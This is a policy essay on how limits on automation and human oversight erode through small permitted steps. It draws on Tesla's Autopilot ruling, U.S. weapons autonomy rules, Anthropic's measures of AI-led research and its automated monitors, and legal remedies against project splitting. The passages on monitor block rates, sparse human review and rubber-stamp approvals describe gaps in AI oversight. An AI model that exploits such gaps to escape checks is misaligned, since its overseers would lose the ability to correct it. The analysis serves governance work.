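The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in 2025, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV adopted the judge's proposed decision in December 2025. The department found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

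Insurance Journal reported that Tesla could avoid a suspension of its licences by either no longer calling its driver-assistance software Autopilot or confirming that its cars could operate without active monitoring by a human. The second option would have amounted to declaring the cars autonomous. Tesla gave up the name, though it complained that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem. It had already added wording to "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise. The California DMV confirmed in February 2026 that these steps were enough (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

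The remedy required a change of name, but no change to how the software drives or who watches the road. Electrek (2026) reports that in January Tesla chose to discontinue Autopilot in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards the supervised version of Full Self-Driving. Tesla also replaced that version's one-time price of $8,000 with a subscription at $99 a month. The subscription change took effect on the day of the DMV's deadline. Electrek found the timing hard to ignore, but it does not establish why Tesla made the change. If Electrek is right that owners were steered towards Full Self-Driving, a case about exaggerated autonomy ended with more drivers being offered the more automated product.

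The case is weak evidence that anyone eroded a limit in small steps. The DMV held that the cars "cannot now, operate as autonomous vehicles", so by its account Tesla had not crossed the limit. Tesla overstated its cars' autonomy, whereas the lender with the 16-second reviews understates its system's. California has shown that it can punish overstatement. A regulator who suspected a carmaker of understatement would have to argue that the driver's supervision was not real, but the standard sets the level of automation regardless of what the driver actually does.

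Carmakers have commercial reasons to move to Level 3, because they could then tell customers that drivers may stop watching the road. They also have a reason to stay at Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road and is the obvious person to blame for a crash. Neither incentive reliably leads carmakers to declare a level that matches what drivers do.

### Weapons that wait for approval

American military policy treats weapons differently depending on whether they select their own targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must, with some exceptions, review them before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous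 weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need that review.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to perform functions such as finding and identifying possible targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, prioritizing targets, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to its target. The operator must keep control of the decision to select the target.

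Suppose software watches 5,000 vehicles, nominates 40 as possible targets, ranks them and proposes when to fire. An officer looks at each of the top ten for 20 seconds and approves them all. She has selected the targets, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though she spent only 200 seconds on them. She has one advantage over the hiring manager who never saw the 280 applicants ranked too low for an interview, because the people a wrong nomination would kill are among the cases she reviews. But she can save them only if she has a source of information besides the software.

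The directive also does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", to unarmed platforms or to cyber capabilities. If the nominating software runs on a computer at headquarters, the military could class it as planning software and apply the directive only to the weapon that fires. Much of the judgement would then happen in software that the directive doesn't cover.

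Even when a weapon doesn't need senior review, a broader duty applies. The Department of Defense requires designers of both kinds of weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the military uses force. An officer with 20 seconds per target might not have that. But the phrase sets no numerical threshold, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for repeating it without resolving the ambiguity. One argument for leaving the standard vague is that no single amount of judgement would suit every use of force. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, while a planned strike on a building may allow days. However, the standard gives an inspector little help in deciding whether 20 seconds is enough.

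CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the wording has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the states in those talks asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in 2026. The group's 2025 draft, like the American directive, concerned weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Agreement on that wording would leave the same steps of nomination, ranking and timing open to automation.

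A contract dispute in the United States centred on a similar phrase. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not by itself stop a model from finding and ranking targets for a person to approve.

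The definitions permit some ways of dividing the work, but that doesn't show that any military divided a system to escape review. Military planners had practical reasons to automate the search for targets long before the directive existed.

### How Anthropic measures automated research

AI companies are openly automating their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the trend went far enough, a system could design and build its own successor without people, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

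To track the trend, the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, sets out the levels that matter here:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
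| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | The whole task | Nothing |

In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26 per cent, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

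That definition is demanding, and work can easily fall short of it. If a researcher types one line telling Claude which problem to work on, and Claude does everything else for a week, the week's work is not AL5. The lower boundary also depends on how people divide their requests. A researcher who gives Claude a project in one prompt and checks the result has let it lead. If she splits the same project into six prompts and glances at the output between them, a rater could reasonably call that close direction and lower the rating to AL3, even though she may have contributed almost nothing extra.

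The word "supervises" also covers a wide range. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two records per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore looked at one record in every one or two million through this channel. Researchers also see their own agents' results during their normal work, so people check more than this rate suggests, but the index does not measure how much more.

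### OpenAI's automated intern

In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

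This milestone concerns the length of task a system can handle, while Anthropic's index concerns the share of work it does, so the two cannot be compared directly.

The statement about priorities gives outsiders little information about how much of the work people still do. A research director might set five priorities a year while agents carry out 10,000 tasks to pursue them. She would still be setting priorities if agents also read the literature, ran the pilot experiments and wrote the two-page memo she used to choose the five. The half-page summary put the lender's loan officers in the same position.

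### Why a threshold of full automation stays silent

A company might promise to stop and seek outside approval once AI does any of its research fully autonomously. On Anthropic's figures, the company would not have had to stop in February or August. It would not have to stop even if Claude led 99 per cent of the work, as long as a member of staff wrote each opening prompt. If the company had instead promised to stop and report when the share of AI-led work reached 10, 25 and 50 per cent, it would have had to do so twice by August.

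A test of full replacement had already proved hard to use. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The employees may well have been right. But a yes-or-no test of whether the model could replace a colleague does not measure partial automation, and the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the following six months.

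Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

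Yet METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Together, these findings are the clearest case against a threshold of full automation. If METR is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of a leading laboratory, or accounted for most of that increase, while people remained in control of the research. Anyone worried about the pace who waited for full autonomy would have missed this acceleration.

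The evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map. METR warned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, 12 times as productive as when unaided, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If it is roughly right, most of the extra output is not turning into faster progress.

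### Whether a published share is warning enough

Anthropic could fairly reply that it gave warning before full autonomy by publishing the 26 per cent figure. Publishing a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months lets people follow the change as it happens, which is more useful than a warning given only at full autonomy. The lender published nothing comparable about its officers' reading time. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic also plans to repeat the measurements and let outside evaluators check them. It has also urged other developers to publish similar figures using a public method.

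The reply is largely right about information, but it is weaker on whether the information can be trusted, since Anthropic chose the tasks, drew on its own Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to produce the ratings. Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

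The share of work led by AI can also mislead when everyone reports it honestly. Before the index existed, a reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that having AI changes what work a company does. If staff who used to complete 100 tasks a week hand 26 of them to Claude, Claude leads 26 per cent of the work. If the staff instead keep all 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 new ones that nobody had time for before, it leads 35 out of 135, which is also about 26 per cent, even though the staff have given up none of their work.

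The index also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Anthropic publishes the figure, now 26 per cent, and would do no more than that if it reached 60 per cent. Readers who compare each new figure only with the last may get used to the rise, much as the lender's compliance department did with its release notes. The index is useful as a warning only if someone has decided in advance which figure calls for a response.

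Anthropic's own safety policy contains a different kind of threshold, based on pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought its "dramatic acceleration" threshold had probably been crossed already. Such a threshold can be crossed while every project still has a human supervisor. It is also vague, since people can disagree about what counts as dramatic, and Cotra was giving her own reading. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its analysis of where it stands against the policy.

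## How other fields stop a whole from being split into permitted parts

Road builders, bank customers, taxpayers and makers of medical devices have avoided crossing legal thresholds by dividing up what they do. Over the decades, lawmakers and courts have responded mostly in four ways. They add up the parts, punish the intent to split, treat a linked series of steps as one act, or compare each change with a fixed starting point.

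### Adding up the parts

European Union law requires an environmental impact assessment before an authority approves any project likely to have significant environmental effects. Some projects, such as motorways, always need one. For many others, each member state decides which need one and may set size thresholds. Assessments take time and money, so a developer gains by keeping a project below the threshold.

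The rule against splitting projects comes from the CJEU's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). The European Commission took Ireland to court over its thresholds of 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation, below which projects needed no assessment. In one of the Commission's examples, peat extraction began at Clonfinane Bog in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, but covered more than 50 by the time anyone raised the question of an assessment in 1996. In another, a survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, found 59 new reclamation sites totalling 256 hectares. The average site was a little over 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold.

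Ireland's forestry rule already counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But ten different developers could each plant 69 hectares side by side and create a 690-hectare forest that nobody had to assess.

Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds. The Court said the Commission didn't have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law. A state that relies on a size threshold must make sure that developers cannot defeat the purpose of the law by splitting their projects.

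Madrid tested the rule a few years later. The city divided the rebuilding of almost all of its M-30 ring road into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for road works longer than five kilometres, and only one of the 15 exceeded that length. By some estimates the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25 per cent. The city said that it had never meant to avoid the directive and that the works would benefit the environment. The CJEU held in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) that expected benefits do not remove the need for an assessment and that, whatever the developer intended, the directive's purpose "cannot be circumvented by the splitting of projects".

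The arithmetic is simple once someone has decided which parts belong together. The CJEU left that decision to the Spanish court, which had to consider how close together and how similar the works were, and how they interacted. So even a threshold in kilometres, which looks like a bright-line rule, depends on a standard that requires judgement.

A border can divide a project too. An Italian company planned a power line with 7.4 kilometres in Austria and about 41 in Italy, when lines of more than 15 kilometres needed an environmental assessment. The Austrian regional government counted only its own section and found that the line didn't need one. In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the CJEU told Austria to count the entire line. A similar difficulty arises when a lender's software suppliers answer to different authorities.

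The Court has also objected to thresholds based only on size, because a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It repeated this objection in May 2023 in a case about an urban development in Vienna, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess*. This covers cases that adding up the parts of a project would miss, where a single small part is harmful by itself.

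The remedy is well established in law, but enforcement has been poor. The M-30 was almost complete when the Court ruled, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*. Ireland changed its law after the 1999 judgment, but the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the European Commission decided in June 2026 to take it to court again. The Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* describes significant peat cutting that still takes place without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The Commission blames a lack of local enforcement and doesn't claim that anyone divided those sites on purpose.

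Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, focused on Spain and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. He also found that efforts to prevent it had concentrated on developers who avoid assessment altogether, although projects can be split in other ways. The rule against splitting will probably remain in place despite the EU's current attempt to speed up assessments because, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026), the proposed regulation would not directly amend the assessment directives.

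### Punishing the intent to split

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which helps investigators find money laundering and tax evasion, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a page by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. A customer with $27,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring.

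The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from causing a bank to fail to file a report, or trying to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

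A prosecutor who can prove that a customer kept deposits small to avoid the bank's reporting requirement doesn't have to wait for them to reach any total. But a $9,000 deposit is lawful if the customer simply had $9,000 to deposit.

In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a customer knew about the reports and meant to prevent one.

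Investigators can see a pattern of deposits, but they have to infer its purpose. In January 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the Dehko family, who ran a grocery store in Michigan and often deposited slightly less than $10,000. Their insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they took cash to the bank before they had more than that. The IRS charged nobody and instead used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected to an offence without convicting the owner. It later returned the money.

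The Dehkos were not an isolated case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that about nine out of ten involved money from a lawful source. Some of those owners may still have broken the law, which forbids splitting up even honest earnings to avoid a report. But Congress had wanted the reports to expose other crimes, and the IRS was mostly taking money from people who had not committed any. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money from an illegal source and money structured to hide another crime.

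A similar offence for AI delegation would, like any ban on evasion, miss a lender that drifted past the limit without intending to. If a regulator tried to close that gap by inferring intent from ten small changes in a row, she would also punish lenders that had only installed each software release when it came out. Like the grocers, these lenders have an innocent reason for a suspicious pattern. Colorado's presumption avoids this problem because it depends on how a firm uses an output, whatever the firm's motives.

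### Judging the series as one act

American tax law sometimes taxes the same result differently depending on how the taxpayer reached it, so taxpayers can save money by adding steps. Judges responded with the step-transaction doctrine. The US Tax Court, quoted in The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine*, describes a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court can ignore the stops and tax the direct route. In *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989), the Supreme Court said that tax may depend on "a realistic view of the entire transaction" (quoted by Asset Preservation).

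Super Market Developers lost a large tax deduction this way. In 1980 it reported selling the assets of a subsidiary, Weston, for $2,353,258 less than its shares in Weston had cost, and it claimed the difference as a loss. In outline, it had passed Weston to a buyer and immediately bought back everything except the one business the buyer wanted. The IRS argued that the company had in effect closed Weston and kept most of its assets, for which a parent company cannot claim a loss. According to Tax Notes, a federal court in Kansas treated the steps as a single transaction and agreed. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1991.

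Courts use three tests to decide when to join steps, which Golding & Golding's *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained* defines. Applied to the lender, they would call for different evidence:

| Test | A court joins the steps if | Possible evidence at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | the taxpayer had already promised to take the later step when it took the earlier one | a contract from the first year to buy summary, scoring and drafting tools |
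| Mutual interdependence | the earlier step would have been pointless without the later one | costly data software whose only use was to feed a score |
| End result | the steps were all parts of a plan to reach one outcome | a budget proposal that counts the savings from all ten changes |

A binding commitment is the easiest of these to prove because there is usually a document, but taxpayers can also avoid it most easily, by not signing. Negotiations alone have often not been enough, according to Wood LLP. The Supreme Court once suggested that courts could not join steps without such a commitment, but most courts have found that far too rigid, as California Tax Lawyer (2002) reports. They therefore rely mainly on the other two tests, which require more judgement.

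The interdependence test does not combine steps that could each have happened without the others. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the taxpayers had sold three parcels of land to a conservation charity below market value and claimed tax deductions for the discount. The IRS wanted to treat the three sales as one. The court refused because the charity held separate options on the parcels and could have bought any of them alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.

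Most of the lender's changes resemble those parcels. A summary tool saves time even if the lender never buys a scoring tool, and a scoring tool is useful even if the officers keep reading every file. Courts are also less likely to join steps that are separated by a long gap. A lender that makes ten useful changes over several years, with no plan for the whole, would probably pass all three tests.

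Where the doctrine does apply, it is less severe than the law on structuring. It can apply even if nobody was dishonest and every step was legal, and the basic consequence is that the taxpayer pays the tax due on what really happened. A regulator with a similar power could treat ten cuts in review time as a single cut from 15 minutes to 16 seconds, then decide whether the rule permits that. The drawback is uncertainty, because the doctrine's tests can lead to different results on the same facts, and a firm may not learn which test a court will prefer until years after it has acted.

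### Comparing each change with a fixed starting point

Makers of most new medical devices in the United States can sell them without proving their safety from scratch. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The regulator then clears it under a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98 per cent of devices that need review before sale take this route.

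The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new 510(k) submission for any change to a cleared device that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and for major changes in its intended use. If a maker compared each version only with the previous one, small changes could add up to a large one without ever triggering this requirement. In its guidance, the FDA therefore tells makers to compare each new version with the one it most recently cleared. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* explains that makers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

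Suppose a 10 per cent change in a drug pump's flow rate would be significant, and each new version adds 3 per cent of the cleared pump's rate. Each step is well below the threshold, but the fourth version runs 12 per cent faster than the cleared pump, so the maker must apply for clearance before selling it. To work this out, the maker needs only the cleared pump's specification and a threshold, not a theory about where small changes become large ones.

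Fixed baselines create work, and the people who have to do it may object. The FDA tried to update its 1997 guidance on device changes in 2011. Industry claimed that the new version would increase submissions exponentially, and in 2012 Congress passed a law to withdraw it, according to Sidley (2017). The agency did not issue a final replacement until 2017. In that document, it said it did not intend to significantly change its policy on when makers must apply.

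The larger weakness is that every clearance resets the baseline, which the rule on changes was supposed to keep fixed. Once the FDA has cleared the pump at 112 per cent of the original flow rate, the maker can reach 121 per cent over three more versions before it has to apply again. A competitor can also use the faster pump as the predicate for its own. The last device in such a chain can be far from the first even if each is close to the one before it, a problem critics call predicate creep.

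*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one implant's ancestry through 95 different devices. Makers could obtain clearance by pointing to earlier devices, or parts of them, that might have been cleared in the same way. The implant's manufacturer, DePuy, recalled its metal-on-metal hips in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

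Creep gets more scrutiny than the lender's ten cuts, because the FDA reviews every new link and can demand test results when the technology differs. Shapiro defends the procedure as the right one for most devices, and a long ancestry does not make a device dangerous, since many of the changes will have been improvements. One failed hip is little evidence of how often the procedure goes wrong, but it shows that an agency can examine each comparison and still approve a device that nobody has compared with a distant ancestor or tested thoroughly in patients.

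### What control lacks that cash has

Adding up the parts requires a quantity that can be summed. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000, and hectares and kilometres are nearly as simple to add, but control over a decision has no agreed unit. Officer-hours can be added, but they measure time, and an hour with the full file gives an officer more control than an hour with a summary. Anthropic's share of AI-led work is a more direct measure, but it can change when a researcher splits one prompt into six.

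Even with an agreed unit, adding up losses of control could give the wrong total, because the losses interact. Suppose the lender's software proposes to refuse 100 sound applicants, and officers with 15 minutes and the full file reverse 90 of those refusals. If the lender cuts their time to five minutes, they reverse 80, because they know which documents to open. If it instead replaces the file with a summary, they also reverse 80, because they have time to ring the applicant. If it does both, they reverse 20. Each change alone reduces the number of reversals by 10, but together they reduce it by 70. A regulator would have to measure the finished arrangement, since adding the separate effects would give her a reduction of only 20.

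Some organisations have emails and strategy papers that prove intent. Such evidence will be rare where people loosen limits gradually without planning to, and scarce even among people who do so deliberately once they know that investigators read emails. Official advice to relax human checks as software is shown to be reliable also gives almost every step a respectable purpose.

Links between steps are easier to find. Suppliers publish plans for future releases, and managers often justify an expensive first stage by the savings they expect from later ones. A regulator could treat those stages as one without accusing anyone of bad faith. She would have more trouble doing this with cheap changes that each pay for themselves, and AI tools make many such changes possible.

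A recorded starting point can work even if no manager is at fault and nobody planned the changes. It does not need a universal unit of control, as long as people repeat the same measurement. Any organisation can create one, but only before the first change, when the existing arrangement seems too ordinary to measure. The choice of what to record also matters. If the lender had recorded only that an officer signs every refusal, a comparison years later would show no change.

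## Definitions of autonomy that resist splitting

A rule has to define what it measures before anyone can record a useful starting point, and rule makers have no settled definition of autonomy to borrow. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research and finds no standard meaning even for "AI agent". OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither company wrote its description to stop a firm from dividing up a task.

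A split-resistant definition gives the same result for a transfer of control however an organisation divides it into parts or steps. The five conditions below are an original proposal that draws on the lender's case and the legal remedies for splitting. No regulator has adopted or tested them. Let A be the measured autonomy of an arrangement and T the limit. The rule applies once A reaches T.

1. If parts that each score below T combine into an arrangement that scores T or more, the rule applies to the combination.
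2. The assessor measures change from the arrangement that was originally approved.
3. Workflows in which people have the same influence over the result get the same score, whatever the organisation calls them.
4. A human act counts only as far as it could change the outcome.
5. Ordinary tools stay permitted.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, state a formal version of the condition on combinations for software agents that act under permissions. A sequence of actions is allowed only if each action is allowed and the whole sequence meets a separate constraint, for example on cumulative risk. In their example, an institution lets a user draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbids anyone to do both in one workflow. The lender could similarly let software select the facts for some files and propose the outcome for others, but never do both for the same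 file. Checking each step separately would not reveal a breach, so the rule needs a clause about the whole sequence.

The condition on human acts follows from what makes a review effective. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her interventions work. These factors multiply. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong refusals leave a trace on the officer's screen, she recognises half of those, and her managers let 90 per cent of her reversals stand. She corrects 36 per cent of the wrong refusals (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). If only 10 per cent leave a trace because the summary is shorter, she corrects 4.5 per cent, although her skill and authority are the same.

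Appeals count on the same terms as other human acts. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), written in a personal capacity by a British government science adviser, names contestability as one of three tests of human involvement, along with controllability and authority. But if the lender wrongly refuses 400 applicants and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer can correct only eight of the refusals.

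### Where one system ends

A definition that counts combinations of tools as single systems makes it hard to exempt ordinary tools. A thermostat switches on a boiler when the room is cold, without anyone approving each switch. The boiler burns gas from a network that software helps to balance, and trading algorithms affect the gas price. If every connection turns two things into one system, the thermostat is part of a highly automated energy market, and a rule that covers the market also covers the thermostat. Each link is about as reasonable as the one before it, so this is another sorites. A narrow boundary causes the opposite problem, because it splits each of the lender's refusals into a score, a summary and a letter, none of which counts as a refusal on its own.

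The system being assessed has no natural boundary, and researchers draw it in different places. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a framework in which the system around a self-driving car includes the traffic, the law and political institutions. Manheim and Homewood let the managers in their factory example choose the boundary, but add that if something outside a system controls its output, people should evaluate the two together. Under that rule, the lender could not cite its officers as a separate safeguard while leaving them out of the measurement.

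A rule maker can prevent some splitting by defining the system according to an outcome that matters to someone, such as a refused loan. Every step that could have changed the decision, from the application to the letter, then counts as part of one system. For a lender, this includes the applicant's score, the summary, the choice of queue and the officer's review, whichever firm supplied the software. It excludes the program that prints the letter, because replacing that program would not change the decision.

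This method can treat the same device differently in two settings. A household thermostat makes no decision about anyone's rights, but an energy company that remotely turns down 50,000 thermostats during a cold spell is deciding who will be cold. A rule maker could reasonably cover the company's software but not the household thermostat.

Someone still has to judge which outcomes matter and how far back to trace the inputs to a decision. A credit score may rest on a phone company's record of late payments, which the company may have used software to produce. The rule maker could exclude firms that did not know their data would affect a loan, but this would reward firms for not asking. Any stopping point will leave some gap like this. It is still safer for the rule maker to set the stopping point in advance than to let the lender choose it after deciding what to automate.

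### Half of fifteen minutes

Suppose the lender needs fresh approval once review time falls below half of the original 15 minutes, which is 7 minutes 30 seconds. The first change cuts review time to 10 minutes, which needs no approval, but the second cuts it to 6 minutes 40 seconds, which does. If each change were instead compared with the review time just before it, the lender would never need approval, because each change cuts that time by only a third.

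Under this rule, the lender cannot cut review time below half the original without asking, however small the steps. If each change cuts review time by a fraction c, the rule applies at the first change n for which (1 − c)ⁿ is less than ½. With cuts of 9 per cent, that is the eighth change, which would bring review time to 7 minutes 3 seconds. With cuts of 1 per cent, it is the 69th, which would bring it to just under 7 minutes 30 seconds.

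An approval that resets the baseline removes this protection, as it does for medical devices. Over ten changes, the lender would then ask for approval only at every second one, each time for a cut of about 56 per cent, and the five approvals would reduce the time from 15 minutes to 16 seconds. The regulator can prevent this by keeping 15 minutes as the baseline when it approves a new arrangement.

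Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates that could drift in the same way. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the developer would renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment. The paper suggests faster renewal for minor updates, based on the approval of an earlier version. This would save work, but a developer who made only minor updates might never have the agent fully examined again.

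Review time is a rough measure of scrutiny, because the lender could give officers the same 15 minutes but replace the file with a summary. The time threshold therefore works better as a reason to examine the arrangement than as proof that people have lost control.

### Testing definitions that look for a person

Three cases can test any definition of autonomy. The first is the lender after ten changes, when an officer signs each refusal after 16 seconds. The second is the same arrangement with the software split between two suppliers, one selling the score and the other turning it into a proposed outcome and a letter. The third is a thermostat. If the rule exists to keep people in charge of refusals, the definition should put both versions of the lender over the limit, but not the thermostat.

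The simplest definition calls a system autonomous if no person takes part. It gives the wrong answer in all three cases. The lender does not count as autonomous because a person signs, and each supplier can point to the same signature. The thermostat counts as autonomous because nobody approves its switching.

Writers on weapons reached a similar conclusion about requiring an operator somewhere in the chain. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics find this requirement too loose, because operators have limited information and little time, and the way a machine presents information can bias them. Crick cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often assume people can do checks that the evidence shows they cannot do reliably.

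Some definitions treat autonomy as a scale of levels rather than a yes-or-no question. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. At a level near the middle, the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves. Once the lender's software proposes outcomes for officers to approve, the lender stays at that level whether officers spend several minutes reading or 16 seconds.

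Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At the consultant level, the agent might ask her what the report should contain. At the approver level, it picks a format and asks her to confirm it. The lender's officers have also become approvers, so a ban on the observer level would not affect them.

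Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for the approver level, and they observe that an agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that needs none. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI. The lender could therefore have a second program approve the first program's refusals, and the first would still be at the approver level with no person involved. A law that adopted these levels would need to require a human approver.

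They also propose a test that does not rely on job titles. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then add human help in stages until it reaches a required score. The less help it needs, the higher its level. If the lender's software is accurate enough to pass alone, it gets the top level, which is correct after ten changes. But equally accurate software would also get the top level if the lender's officers still read every file for 15 minutes. The test measures how much help the software needs, whereas an autonomy limit concerns how much influence people have.

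Accuracy is a poor measure even of how much help a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A rule maker could set a limit of ten unattended steps, but a firm could comply by merely having someone click a button at every tenth step.

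People have more reason to manipulate levels when money depends on them. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, proposes five levels for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. The user is mostly liable at low levels, and more of the liability moves to the developer at high levels. A supplier to the lender would have a reason to keep an approval button in its product, because the button would help keep liability with the lender.

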